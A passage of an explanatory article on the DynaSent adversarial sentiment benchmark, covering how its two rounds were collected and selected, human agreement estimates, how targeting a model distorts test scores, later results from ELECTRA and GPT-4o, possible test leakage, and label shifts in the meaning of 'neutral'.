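Potts and colleagues first tried two versions of Round 2 in small pilots. Some workers received a prompt sentence and others wrote from scratch. Many of those writing from scratch discovered that they could mention somebody else's opinion and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences used this trick. Individual workers also found more peculiar tricks and used them repeatedly.

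Each such sentence may be a fair test, but many of them together create a new cue. Suppose that 60 training sentences begin with "They said it would be" and 57 of them are negative. A classifier can learn to predict a negative label from those opening words without learning how the denial affects the sentiment. It would then mislabel "They said it would be great, and they were right". It would still score well on any test sentences by the same workers, so it would appear to handle denial better than before.

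The pilots supported using prompts. Almost nobody submitted the prompt unchanged or ignored it completely. Some workers made small changes, while others rewrote most of the sentence. The edited sentences were longer than those written from scratch and closer in length to the natural sentences of Round 1.

The edited sentences also had a wider vocabulary. Longer texts tend to contain more distinct words, so Potts and colleagues controlled for length. They drew 100 sentences from one version of the task, picked five words from each, and counted the distinct words among the 500. They repeated this 500 times for each version. The samples from edited sentences contained far more distinct words and again resembled Round 1 more closely.

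Some of this variety comes from the Yelp reviewers. A worker who changes three words in a sentence about a dentist contributes little of its vocabulary, though the dataset still gains a sentence about a dentist. The comparison also concerns the form of the sentences, and Potts and colleagues did not report training one model on edited sentences and another on invented ones to see which generalised better. Because every prompt came from Yelp, the edited sentences mostly stay close to the subjects of online reviews.

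Potts and colleagues stopped collecting sentences written from scratch. They kept the existing ones in the training set, marked so that other researchers can remove them, and excluded them from the development and test sets.

### The test sentences and the human estimate

The two rounds have these sizes:

| Majority label | Round 1 training | Round 1 development / test | Round 2 training | Round 2 development / test |
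|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 21,391 | 1,200 / 1,200 | 6,038 | 240 / 240 |
| Negative | 14,021 | 1,200 / 1,200 | 4,579 | 240 / 240 |
| Neutral | 45,076 | 1,200 / 1,200 | 2,448 | 240 / 240 |
| Mixed | 3,900 | 0 / 0 | 3,334 | 0 / 0 |
| No majority | 10,071 | 0 / 0 | 2,136 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 94,459 | 3,600 / 3,600 | 18,535 | 720 / 720 |

Nearly half of the Round 1 training sentences are neutral, compared with 13% in Round 2. Reviews contain many plain statements of fact, and workers trying to fool a sentiment model apparently write fewer of them.

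The development and test sets follow stricter rules than the training sets. In both rounds, the three labels are equally common, and at least four of the five workers agreed on each sentence's label. Potts and colleagues also chose the sentences so that the round's target model would perform at chance, with an F1 of 33.3 for every label. For example, Model 0 would get this score on the Round 1 test set if it labelled 400 of the 1,200 sentences in each class correctly and divided its errors evenly between the other two labels. The chance-level scores therefore result from the selection, and the target model may label a third of the test sentences correctly.

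Each round also has its own rule. In Round 1, the star rating of the original review must not help predict the sentence's label, so inferring whether the reviewer was generally pleased doesn't improve a classifier's accuracy. In Round 2, every development and test sentence comes from a different prompt. Otherwise, a classifier could be trained on one worker's edit of a sentence about parking and tested on another edit of the same sentence.

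To estimate how well people do, Potts and colleagues shuffled the five responses to each sentence and dealt them out to five imaginary annotators. They scored each of these annotators against the majority label and averaged the results:

| | Round 1 test F1 | Round 2 test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| Negative | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Neutral | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Average | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The rule on agreement limits what these estimates can be. Every test sentence has either no dissenting response or exactly one. If q is the share of sentences with one, the average accuracy of the imaginary annotators is

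accuracy = 1 − q/5

Even if one worker dissented on every sentence, accuracy would be 80%. An F1 of 88 suggests that at least six in ten Round 1 test sentences had a dissenter. Sentences that split the workers more evenly are excluded from the test, so the estimate does not measure how consistently people label review sentences in general.

Potts and colleagues call the estimates conservative because a single careless response to a clear sentence lowers them. They point out that 614 of the 1,280 workers who labelled Round 1 development and test sentences never disagreed with the majority, and neither did 116 of the 244 in Round 2. But many workers labelled few sentences. Across all of Round 2, the median was 20 and the most common number was one. Someone who agrees with the majority 88% of the time has about an even chance of a perfect record over five sentences. A worker's own response also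 counts towards the majority, which makes agreement more likely. The perfect records are therefore only limited evidence that people could approach a perfect score.

Potts and colleagues propose using the estimates to decide when a round is solved. Once a model reaches the human average, they would begin collecting a new round.

### What makes the sentences hard

Potts and colleagues published short training sentences from both rounds, along with the target model's prediction and the five responses for each. The model disagreed with the majority of responses on the eight sentences below. The first four are from Round 1 and the rest are from Round 2. The last two columns are an interpretation based on the earlier distinction between irrelevant and insufficient cues.

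| Sentence | Prediction | Majority label | Possible cue | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Alex, I never got that feeling." | positive | neutral (4 of 5) | an employee's first name | irrelevant |
| "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." | negative | neutral (4 of 5) | a gap of several weeks | irrelevant |
| "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" | negative | positive (4 of 5) | "mistaken" | insufficient |
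| "However there is a 2 hr seating time limit." | positive | negative (3 of 5) | none obvious | unclear |
| "once upon a time the model made a super decision." | neutral | positive (5 of 5) | a storybook opening | irrelevant |
| "Prices are basically like garage sale prices." | negative | positive (3 of 5) | "garage sale" | insufficient |
| "This concept is really cool in name only." | positive | negative (3 of 5) | "really cool" | insufficient |
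| "Wow, it'd be super cool if you could join us" | positive | neutral (4 of 5) | "super cool" | insufficient |

The name "Alex" may signal a positive review, as "Spielberg" does in film reviews, because customers often name an employee they want to praise. The sentence leaves "that feeling" unexplained, and most workers saw no sentiment in it. A gap of three weeks probably appears more often in complaints about slow service, but here the customer may have chosen the date. "Once upon a time" usually opens a story and conveys no opinion about what follows. The worker who wrote that sentence seems to have enjoyed the contest with the model.

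The insufficient cues fail for different reasons. "In name only" cancels the praise in "really cool". In the invitation, "it'd be" and "if" make the coolness depend on something that has not happened, which Barnes and colleagues would classify as modality. "Mistaken" describes the writer's earlier expectation, and the second half of the sentence suggests that the experience exceeded it. The garage sale example requires some knowledge of the world as well as attention to context, because comparing a shop to a garage sale would be a complaint if it were about the goods but is praise when it is about the prices.

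The sentence about the seating limit has no word that usually expresses praise. To see it as negative, a reader has to know that diners dislike being hurried. Only three of the five workers labeled it negative, while one chose neutral and another mixed. A model's error on this sentence may come more from missing the implied opinion than from relying on a cue.

Nobody has shown that these cues caused the errors. Replacing "Alex" with "the second stylist", or "in name only" with "in every way", would test two of them.

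The selection does not show how common each type is, either, because Potts and colleagues drew one sentence of 30 to 50 characters for each combination of prediction and majority label, whether the combination was rare or common. For three of the eight sentences, only three of five workers agreed on the label, and the development and test sets require four. That requirement makes the test labels more reliable, but it also removes sentences that are difficult because readers have to infer the opinion.

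### No sign of a third round

Potts and colleagues planned to create a second version of DynaSent once models had solved the first. The best classifier they had tried by 2021, based on the pretrained network ELECTRA, reached a macro F1 of 83.1 on Round 1 and 70.8 on Round 2, below the estimated human scores of 88.0 and 90.0. The *Sentiment Analysis on DynaSent* leaderboard on Papers With Code 2 lists a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, from a December 2024 paper, at 89. That score is not labeled by round, so it does not establish that a model has solved both rounds.

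No third round or second version appears to have followed. The loading program on Hugging Face downloads version 1.1 of the dataset, and Potts's course slides, *Supervised sentiment analysis*, describe the same two rounds. Neither source rules out a later release. This evidence suggests that the benchmark is now static, with two fixed test sets, although its creators intended to keep changing it.

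MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks for machine learning, has taken over Dynabench. A notice in the original code repository, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, directs contributors to MLCommons. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and extend it to benchmarks of datasets as well as models. Dynabench is now part of a broader group on data-centric research, along with a project called DataPerf. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, an undated page that was online in July 2025, still describes Dynabench as the basis of the group's benchmarking. It is unclear whether people can still submit sentences to the sentiment task.

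## What a low score on an adversarial test set measures

Model 0, the classifier that Potts and colleagues used to find difficult Yelp sentences, has a macro F1 between 72 and 80 on the standard test sets and 33.3 on the Round 1 test. The drop of about 40 points is a result of the test's design, not a discovery about the model. Potts and colleagues picked the test sentences so that Model 0 would score 33.3, and they could have made the score 20 or 60 by choosing a different mix of its errors and successes.

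### Two equally good models with different scores

Suppose that models A and B label the same 10,000 sentences. Each gets 1,000 wrong, including 500 that both get wrong. A researcher builds a test by randomly drawing 500 sentences that A gets wrong and 250 that A gets right.

A's accuracy on this test is 250/750, or 33%, and would be 33% however accurate A was on the full collection. B gets half of A's errors wrong too, so it labels about 250 of the 500 correctly. B's other 500 errors fall among the 9,000 sentences that A gets right, a rate of 5.6%, so it labels about 236 of the 250 correctly:

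B's accuracy = (250 + 236) / 750 ≈ 65%

Had the researcher started from B's errors, B would have scored 33% and A 65%.

B's score depends mainly on how many errors it shares with A. If the two models' errors fell independently, they would share only about 100, and B would score 90% on the test, the same as on the full collection. If they shared all 1,000, B would score 33%. Such a test can therefore rank models in the wrong order, as two more invented models show:

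| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 sentences | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | all 1,000 | 33% |
| B | 90% | 500 | 65% |
| C | 95% | 500 | 67% |
| D | 85% | 300 | 76% |

D makes three times as many errors as C but still scores nine points higher, because it shares fewer errors with A. Models with similar designs and training data probably share more errors than dissimilar ones, so a test like this puts models that resemble the target model at a disadvantage.

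### The same effect in DynaSent

Each of DynaSent's two target models scores at chance on the round built against it and well above chance on the other (macro F1):

| Model | SST | Yelp | Amazon | Round 1 test | Round 2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 33.3 (target) | 56.8 |
| Model 1 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 33.3 (target) |

Model 0 scores more than 23 points higher than the newer Model 1 on the Round 2 test because Potts and colleagues selected that test using Model 1's errors. After training on the Round 1 sentences, Model 1 lost a few points on Yelp and Amazon, but its scores on those benchmarks and SST did not fall enough to suggest that it had become much worse at classifying sentiment.

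Model 0's score of 56.8 is also not a clean measure of how hard the sentences are. Model 0 and Model 1 started from the same RoBERTa parameters and trained on some of the same reviews, so they presumably make many of the same errors. A model less similar to Model 1 might have scored higher.

Model 1 is right about a third of the time on the published test, but the same collection of sentences could have produced a much higher score. The fooling rate of 19% applies to all the Round 2 sentences, including those with a mixed majority or none. Without those, Model 1 was wrong on roughly 26% of the remaining sentences, so a test set drawn at random from them would have given it an accuracy near 74%.

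Selecting the test sentences lowers the model's score, and it also raises the human estimate. At least four of five workers had to agree on the label for each sentence, so average agreement with the label cannot fall below 80%. On Round 1, Model 0 scored 55 points below the human estimate of 88.0, but selection had fixed Model 0's score at chance and left the human estimate little room to be low.

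The rule also raises the other measure of agreement that Potts and colleagues report, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is zero when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The values are 0.615 for the Round 1 test and 0.667 for the Round 2 test. If one worker had dissented on every sentence, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of workers would still have agreed each time. With about a third of pairs agreeing by chance, kappa would be

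(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.4

The reported values should therefore be compared with a minimum of about 0.4.

### Filtering a test set with eighteen different models

DynaSent has one target model per round, so we can't compare its tests with those a different target would have produced. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made that comparison on other tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 pretrained models separately to filter two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

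Their filtering method, AFLite, removes examples that are easy for a chosen model. It first fine-tunes the model on a small part of the training data and records the model's internal representation of each example. It then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these representations and discards any test example that a large enough share of the classifiers label correctly. It repeats this until few examples are left to remove. Phang and colleagues then tested fully fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

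Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all models. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking also changed with the filtering model. On the two commonsense tests, models that did well on the full test still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. On SNLI and MNLI, filtering with strong models greatly distorted the order. Phang and colleagues offer chance as a partial explanation, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky or unlucky predictions can move a model several places. The filtered test is still a poor tool for ranking if chance affects the order this much.

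When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a pretrained model, the fine-tuned version of that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, a pattern that chance does not explain. The weakest models, already at or near the bottom, did not fall. The filtering used separately trained copies, so the penalty carried over from one copy of a model to another. A RoBERTa classifier that nobody used to build DynaSent could therefore be at a disadvantage on it just because Models 0 and 1 were also RoBERTa classifiers.

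Annotators had also agreed least on the examples that survived filtering. In both inference datasets, agreement fell further as the filtering model became stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for them and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, because accuracy counts the majority label as correct even when the vote is three to two.

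DynaSent's agreement rule prevents the worst cases of this problem by keeping sentences with three-to-two votes out of its test sets. The selection could still favour sentences with one dissenting vote over those with unanimous labels, and most Round 1 test sentences do seem to have had a dissenting vote.

Phang and colleagues had much less evidence on examples that people write to fool a model. They tested their models on Adversarial NLI after training them only on ordinary inference data. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance on the last two of the dataset's three rounds, where it had been a target. Most other models scored around chance, and only the largest ones did better. Results on a question-answering dataset were broadly similar. Only two of the 18 models had been targets in these datasets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much being a target further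 lowers a model's score.

These results matter for DynaSent because people have used it to rank models. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes the leaderboards on the Dynabench platform, lists three-label SST and DynaSent as the datasets that determine a model's sentiment score. The leaderboard would therefore score a model built on RoBERTa partly on examples that RoBERTa got wrong. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate many different models and not to use the target model to measure how difficult an adversarial test is. They also suggest selecting examples with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty more evenly but would still favour examples on which people disagree.

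### What the errors still establish

Selection can change how often errors appear in a test, but it cannot create them. The Round 2 test contains about 480 sentences that Model 1 mislabels even though at least four of five people agree on the label. Anyone who claims that Model 1 understands simple statements of opinion has to explain these errors, however the sentences were found. Researchers can also investigate the errors, for example by changing one phrase in a sentence and checking whether the prediction changes.

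Phang and colleagues likewise accept that adversarial tests can be useful, and their results suggest that the difficulty comes only partly from targeting one model. Filtering with a strong model lowered most other models' scores too, and stronger models still did relatively better on the human-written sets. Model 0's score of 56.8 on Round 2 fits this pattern, since it is well below its scores on standard tests.

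But a list of errors does not give an error rate. Suppose that the eight million Yelp reviews behind Round 1 contain 80 million sentences, and that a classifier labels 99.9% of them correctly. It would still make 80,000 errors, and a test like Round 1's needs only about 2,400 to bring the classifier's score down to chance. Someone who searched long enough could therefore build such a test against an excellent model. For the same reason, the share of sarcastic sentences among the errors may reflect what workers liked to write more than how often sarcasm causes errors in real reviews.

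The fooling rate is more informative than the target model's test score because Potts and colleagues did not fix it in advance. But it depends on how hard people or programs search for errors. Allowing 20 attempts instead of 10 would presumably have raised the Round 2 rate even with the same Model 1. The rate also describes performance against people who are trying to cause errors, which may matter more for a content filter than for a program that sorts hotel reviews.

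The scores of models that were not used to select the sentences are usually the best evidence of how hard those sentences are. A model whose design and training data differ from the target model's is preferable, because it should share fewer of the target model's errors. Several such scores exist for DynaSent.

### Models trained on Amazon reviews

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, included DynaSent in BOSS, a collection of tests for how well models handle data from a new source. For sentiment, they fine-tuned models on 30,000 Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, then tested them on other Amazon reviews and on DynaSent, with its two rounds merged. They also tested larger language models given only a written instruction. T5 is a pretrained network that writes its answer as text, and the smaller T5 model here is the "base" size.

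| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9 | 47.4 | 43.6 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.6 | 51.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, prompted | 75.7 | 54.1 | 21.6 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 82.9 | 70.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 85.6 | 74.5 | 11.2 |

T5 had no role in building DynaSent, yet the smaller version lost 44 points. This is better evidence of a real weakness than Model 0's 33.3, but it is still not an unbiased measurement. Five-sixths of the merged test comes from Round 1, which targeted Model 0, and 78% of Model 0's training texts were Amazon reviews. T5 may have learned some of the same misleading cues from Amazon. The label "neutral" also changes meaning, from a three-star review to a sentence without any opinion. Neutral sentences make up a third of the test, so a model that never recognised them could score at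 most 67%.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for test sets that differed clearly from the Amazon reviews and caused large drops, which is a further form of selection. Another of these sets consisted of tweets from SemEval, a series of shared tasks. The smaller T5 scored 49.9 on the tweets, almost as low as on DynaSent, although nobody had chosen them to fool a classifier. A score can therefore fall by 40 points without adversarial selection when the source of the texts and the use of the labels change.

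Yuan and colleagues tried five established methods for making fine-tuned models more robust. The best raised the smaller T5's DynaSent score from 47.4 to 47.9, and the worst lowered it to 41.8. Prompting a larger language model helped far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored five points lower than the smaller T5 on Amazon reviews but 27 points higher on DynaSent. Its DynaSent score rose to 77.2 with labelled Amazon reviews added to the prompt, and to 79.1 with sentences from DynaSent's training set.

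Other researchers have since used DynaSent in the same way, usually as one test among several. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) takes its sentiment tests from BOSS and states that it does not investigate what makes them challenging. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes DynaSent as a source of difficult examples for models trained on standard sentiment data. That description fits T5 well, but it fits more recent language models much less well.

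### Scores on each round up to 2025

The merged BOSS score doesn't show whether results differ between the two rounds. *Emotions are Subtle* (Mohanty, Goyal and Dotterweich, 2021) and *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025) report the rounds separately. The table gives macro F1 scores. Each figure for the *Emotions are Subtle* models is the best of six configurations, so it slightly overstates their performance.

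| Model | Source | Fine-tuned on both rounds? | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Mohanty and colleagues | yes | 79.0 | 66.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | Mohanty and colleagues | yes | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| ELECTRA Large | Beno | yes | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Beno | no | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | Beno | no | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Beno | yes | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | Beno | yes | 90.6 | 89.0 |
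| Human estimate | Potts and colleagues | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |

After training on DynaSent sentences, RoBERTa did better than BERT on both rounds, even though both target models were RoBERTa classifiers. Belonging to the same family as the targets may still have lowered RoBERTa's scores, but any such effect was too small to cancel its general advantage over BERT.

The prompted GPT-4o models are better evidence of how hard the sentences are, because Beno gave them no DynaSent examples. In one of his two runs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.9% on Round 1, 80.6% on Round 2 and 80.5% on the ordinary SST test. For this model, sentences collected to defeat a classifier were no harder than sentences from film reviews. Its macro F1 was about eight points lower on SST than on either round, probably because of SST's small and poorly defined neutral class.

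GPT-4o still mislabelled about one sentence in five. In some of these cases it may have misunderstood the labels, because Beno's prompt asked for "negative", "neutral" or "positive" without explaining, as the workers' instructions did, that neutral meant a sentence with no sentiment. Adding the workers' definitions to the prompt would help separate these errors from misunderstandings of the sentence.

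Macro F1 on Round 2 rose 47 points, from 33.3 for Model 1 in 2020 to 80.1 for GPT-4o, but not all of this increase comes from better models. Model 1 was the test's target, and Model 0, an older model that was not the target, already scored 56.8. The 23-point gap between Model 0 and GPT-4o is a more reasonable estimate of the improvement, though it may still be too large because Model 0 was closely related to the target and GPT-4o was not.

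Beno's results also explain the GPT-4o score of 89 on the leaderboard mentioned earlier. The leaderboard doesn't list a round, but the score matches the fine-tuned model's on Round 2. That model scored 90.6 on Round 1, above the human estimate. On Round 2 it scored one point below the estimate, but the standard error is about 1.2 points because the test set has only 720 sentences. By the rule that Potts and colleagues proposed, Round 1 is solved and Round 2 is at the threshold.

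Careless responses lower this human estimate, so matching it is a modest achievement. A model could score above it and still mislabel sentences on which all five people agreed.

Beno's figures appear to be the latest published scores for the separate rounds. Much stronger language models have come out since GPT-4o (2024), and they may score higher without any fine-tuning. DynaSent could still show differences between small classifiers, but it probably has little room left to separate the best current models.

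### Test sentences in the training data

Large language models may also score well because the huge collections of public text they were trained on included the test sentences, and perhaps even the correct labels. Yuan and colleagues raise this problem about their own results, noting that it is unclear which datasets are new to such models, so a high score may combine memory with an ability to generalise. This kind of leakage inflates the scores of later models, the opposite of the effect that selection has on a target model's score.

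DynaSent has been public since 2020, before the release of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and anyone can download the test labels, so either model could have trained on them. The Round 1 sentences come from Yelp reviews, so a model could also have seen them without encountering DynaSent. That should help only a little, because Potts and colleagues chose the test sentences so that a review's star rating would not predict the sentence's label. Most Round 2 sentences took their final form when workers wrote them for the dataset, so a model could probably have seen them only by training on a copy of DynaSent.

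Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Beno measured leakage on DynaSent. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If a model has memorised a share m of the test labels and has accuracy t on the remaining sentences, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = m + (1 − m) × t

With an overall accuracy of 81% and 10% of the labels memorised, t would be 79%. With 30% memorised, it would be 73%, and with 50%, 62%. Moderate leakage would therefore lower the estimate of a prompted GPT-4o's ability by a few points, but it would take a lot of leakage to bring the estimate down to Model 0's 56.8 on Round 2. If GPT-4o had memorised most of the labels and were also good at the rest, it would have scored far above 81%.

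The model's similar scores on DynaSent and SST do not rule out memorization, since SST has been public for even longer. One check would be to reword the test sentences while keeping their sentiment. If a model did much worse on the reworded versions and people did not, memorization would be a likely cause. Yuan and colleagues recommend testing on data released after a model's training data ends. For DynaSent, that would mean repeating the Round 1 search on recent reviews, collecting new human labels, and scoring only models that were not used to choose the sentences.

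## What a gain on a newly collected round measures

After Potts and colleagues added the Round 1 sentences to the training data, macro F1 on the Round 1 test rose from 33.3 for Model 0 to 81.4 for Model 1. But Model 1 did no better than Model 0 on SST and did worse on Yelp and Amazon, so the 48-point rise may not reflect a large improvement in how well the model understands sentiment. Each table cell gives Model 0's F1, then Model 1's.

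| Test set | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3 → 80.4 | 33.3 → 80.2 | 33.3 → 83.5 | 33.3 → 81.4 |
| SST | 89.0 → 88.6 | 84.1 → 84.4 | 43.5 → 45.2 | 72.2 → 72.7 |
| Yelp | 90.5 → 83.1 | 89.1 → 79.6 | 59.4 → 56.6 | 79.7 → 73.1 |
| Amazon | 89.4 → 83.3 | 86.6 → 78.8 | 53.7 → 55.4 | 76.6 → 72.5 |

The half-point gain on SST means little, since macro F1 on the SST development set fell from 71.5 to 69.1. Potts and colleagues describe the Round 1 result as a huge jump on their own dataset but make no claim about understanding. They suggest that the losses elsewhere may be an unavoidable result of moving towards their own labels.

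Anyone who does infer better understanding from the jump has to assume that:

- Model 0 would have scored about 33 on these sentences even if nobody had used its errors to select them;
- Model 1 learned about sentiment and not about how this collection came to be;
- the labels mean the same thing in the old and new data;
- the improvement came from the difficult sentences, and not from extra labelled sentences of any kind.

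The assumption about Model 0's score is false, and the others are open to doubt.

### A baseline that selection held down

Potts and colleagues chose the test sentences to bring Model 0 down to chance. A second copy of Model 0, trained on the same reviews with a different random seed, would therefore probably score higher without having learned anything new. Such a copy would be a fairer baseline than Model 0, but they do not report a score for one.

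Yuan and colleagues' T5 models, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They labelled 47% to 51% of the merged DynaSent test correctly. If a fair counterpart of Model 0 also scored about 50, selection would account for 17 of the 48 points. The estimate is crude, because T5 is a different network with less training data and the merged test includes Round 2, but it suggests that selection would leave a substantial gain unexplained.

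### Patterns that the search itself creates

The training and test sentences of Round 1 come from the same collection of Yelp reviews, the same search with Model 0 and the same pool of workers. Such a search can create new correlations. Suppose 100 ordinary Yelp sentences mention an employee by first name, and 70 are positive, 20 neutral and 10 negative. Model 0 labels them all positive. The search favours sentences from one-star reviews, where a positive label conflicts with the rating. Suppose 30 of the 100 come from such reviews, of which 5 are positive, 15 neutral and 10 negative.

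A model trained on the 30 sentences learns to treat a first name as a sign of neutrality. On test sentences from the same search, answering "neutral" is right half the time, while Model 0's "positive" is right one time in six. On the 100 ordinary sentences, "neutral" would be right 20 times and "positive" 70 times. The new model still relies on an irrelevant cue but associates it with a different label. The rules for the Round 1 test do not prevent this, because they balance the labels across the whole test, not for each word.

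Nobody appears to have checked whether Model 1 learned such patterns. Two other classifiers with almost the same Round 1 score show how little we can conclude from that score. The table gives macro F1.

| Classifier | Training on sentiment data | Round 1 | SST | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | reviews and Round 1 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (Mohanty and colleagues) | DynaSent only | 81.4 | 62.2 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
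| GPT-4o, prompted (Beno) | no fine-tuning | 81.0 | 72.1 | – | – |

The RoBERTa classifier trained only on DynaSent matches Model 1 on Round 1 but scores 10 to 20 points lower on the other three tests. Part of the gap on Yelp is there because Mohanty and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which removed much of a typical Yelp review. Raising the limit to 256 improved accuracy on Yelp by around six points. Most SST sentences are too short for the cut to matter, but the gap there is still 10 points. Model 1 also had the advantage of training on labels from those three datasets.

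GPT-4o reached the same Round 1 score of 81 in Beno's 2025 experiments without fine-tuning on the collection. A model can therefore score 81 through general ability or through training on sentences from the same search.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

DynaSent's neutral sentences convey no sentiment, while neutral texts in the older datasets are those with a middle rating. Potts and colleagues relabelled the SST development set with their own process to see how far the two meanings of "neutral" differ.

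| Original SST label | Sentences | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | Now without a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 444 | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 |
| Negative | 428 | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 |
| Neutral | 229 | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

The workers kept the label for 83% of the positive sentences and 84% of the negative ones. Only seven sentences switched between positive and negative, including "Hilariously inept and ridiculous", which SST counts as positive. But just 44 of the 229 neutral sentences, or 19%, stayed neutral.

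Potts and colleagues emphasise the neutral sentences that became mixed or had no majority, which fits their view that middle ratings combine several kinds of sentiment. Those make up 28% of the total, but 53% became positive or negative. One sentence in this second group recommends a film "at the very least for its spasms of absurdist humor", and all five workers called it positive. On SST's slider, faint praise can land near the middle. Under DynaSent's definition, any sign of the author's approval makes a sentence positive unless criticism offsets it. The two datasets therefore also differ in how much sentiment a sentence needs before it stops being neutral.

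This is a label shift in meaning: two datasets use the same label name for different things. It limits what SST scores can show about Model 1. Imagine a classifier that always agrees with the new majority label, and score it against the original SST labels on the 929 sentences whose new majority is positive, negative or neutral. F1 for a class can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions of the class + texts in the class)

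For neutral, the classifier makes 75 predictions, 44 of them correct, and SST has 165 neutral sentences among the 929:

F1 = 2 × 44 / (75 + 165) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives 0.89 for positive and 0.91 for negative, so macro F1 is about 72. The other 172 sentences are mixed or have no majority, and the classifier could label them in any way. Even if it matched SST on all of them, its macro F1 on the full set would be only 80.

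A classifier that had learned DynaSent's definitions perfectly could thus score about as low on SST as Model 0 and Model 1 do. The small changes between the two models on SST are weak evidence that sentiment classification did not improve, and no evidence that it did. Neither set of labels is simply correct, though Potts and colleagues prefer their own. The mismatch is probably worse for Yelp and Amazon, where the neutral texts are whole three-star reviews, most of which express some opinion.

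### Inoculation by fine-tuning

One way to investigate a difficult test set is to give a model a small dose of similar examples and see how it adapts. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start with a model trained on an original dataset, continue its training on a few examples from the difficult dataset, and then test it on both. They distinguish these outcomes:

| Result after the extra training | Likely explanation |
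|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | This type of model cannot handle the difficulty |
| The score on the original test falls | The datasets conflict, for example in label frequencies or accidental cues |

The experiments covered natural language inference and question answering, not sentiment. Some difficulties almost disappeared with extra training. One inference test added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each example, which misled models that treated negation as a sign of contradiction. One model recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on only 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. Extra training barely helped with spelling errors.

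Recovery can be misleading. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples again closed the whole gap for one model, though its accuracy on the original test fell. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they looked at the data. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label neutral, which in this task means that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Three simple rules got over 80% right. The model had probably learned rules like these, so its large gain on the new test is very weak evidence that it learned arithmetic.

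Potts and colleagues applied the method to sentiment by fine-tuning Model 0 on increasingly large random samples of Round 1. They stopped each run when the score on the SST development set had not improved for five passes through the data. F1 on Round 1 rose for all three labels as the samples grew. On the older datasets, F1 for positive and negative stayed high, falling slightly with the larger samples, but F1 for neutral fell drastically.

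This result is consistent with a conflict between the datasets. Potts and colleagues attribute it largely to the different meanings of "neutral", and the relabelled SST sentences support this explanation. A classifier that has learned the new definition should lose points when scored against the old labels. But the curves alone cannot establish this explanation, because accidental cues in the Round 1 sentences could produce the same pattern.

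Label frequencies may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues warn that the method is less informative when the new examples are heavily skewed towards one label, because a model can learn to predict that label more often. Of the Round 1 training sentences with a positive, negative or neutral majority, 56% are neutral, compared with 21% of Model 0's original training data. Model 0 may have started to predict neutral too often, which would lower its neutral F1 on the older datasets even if the meaning of the label had not changed.

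Partly because of these results, Potts and colleagues trained Model 1 from the original RoBERTa parameters instead of continuing from Model 0. That seems to have avoided the collapse. Model 1's neutral F1 is 2.8 points below Model 0's on the Yelp test and slightly above it on SST and Amazon.

### What else changed between the two models

Most of Model 1's losses on Yelp and Amazon are in the positive and negative classes. On Yelp, F1 fell by 7.4 points for positive and 9.5 for negative. The different meanings of "neutral" may have contributed, as may several other changes to the training data.

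| Training examples | Model 0 | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small customer review set | 3,771 | 3,771 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| SST sentences and phrases | 159,274 | 477,822 (each used three times) |
| Yelp reviews | 650,000 | 90,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Round 1 sentences | 0 | 1,024,248 (94,459 different sentences) |
| Total | 3,838,045 | 2,020,841 |
| Share labelled neutral | 21% | 42% |

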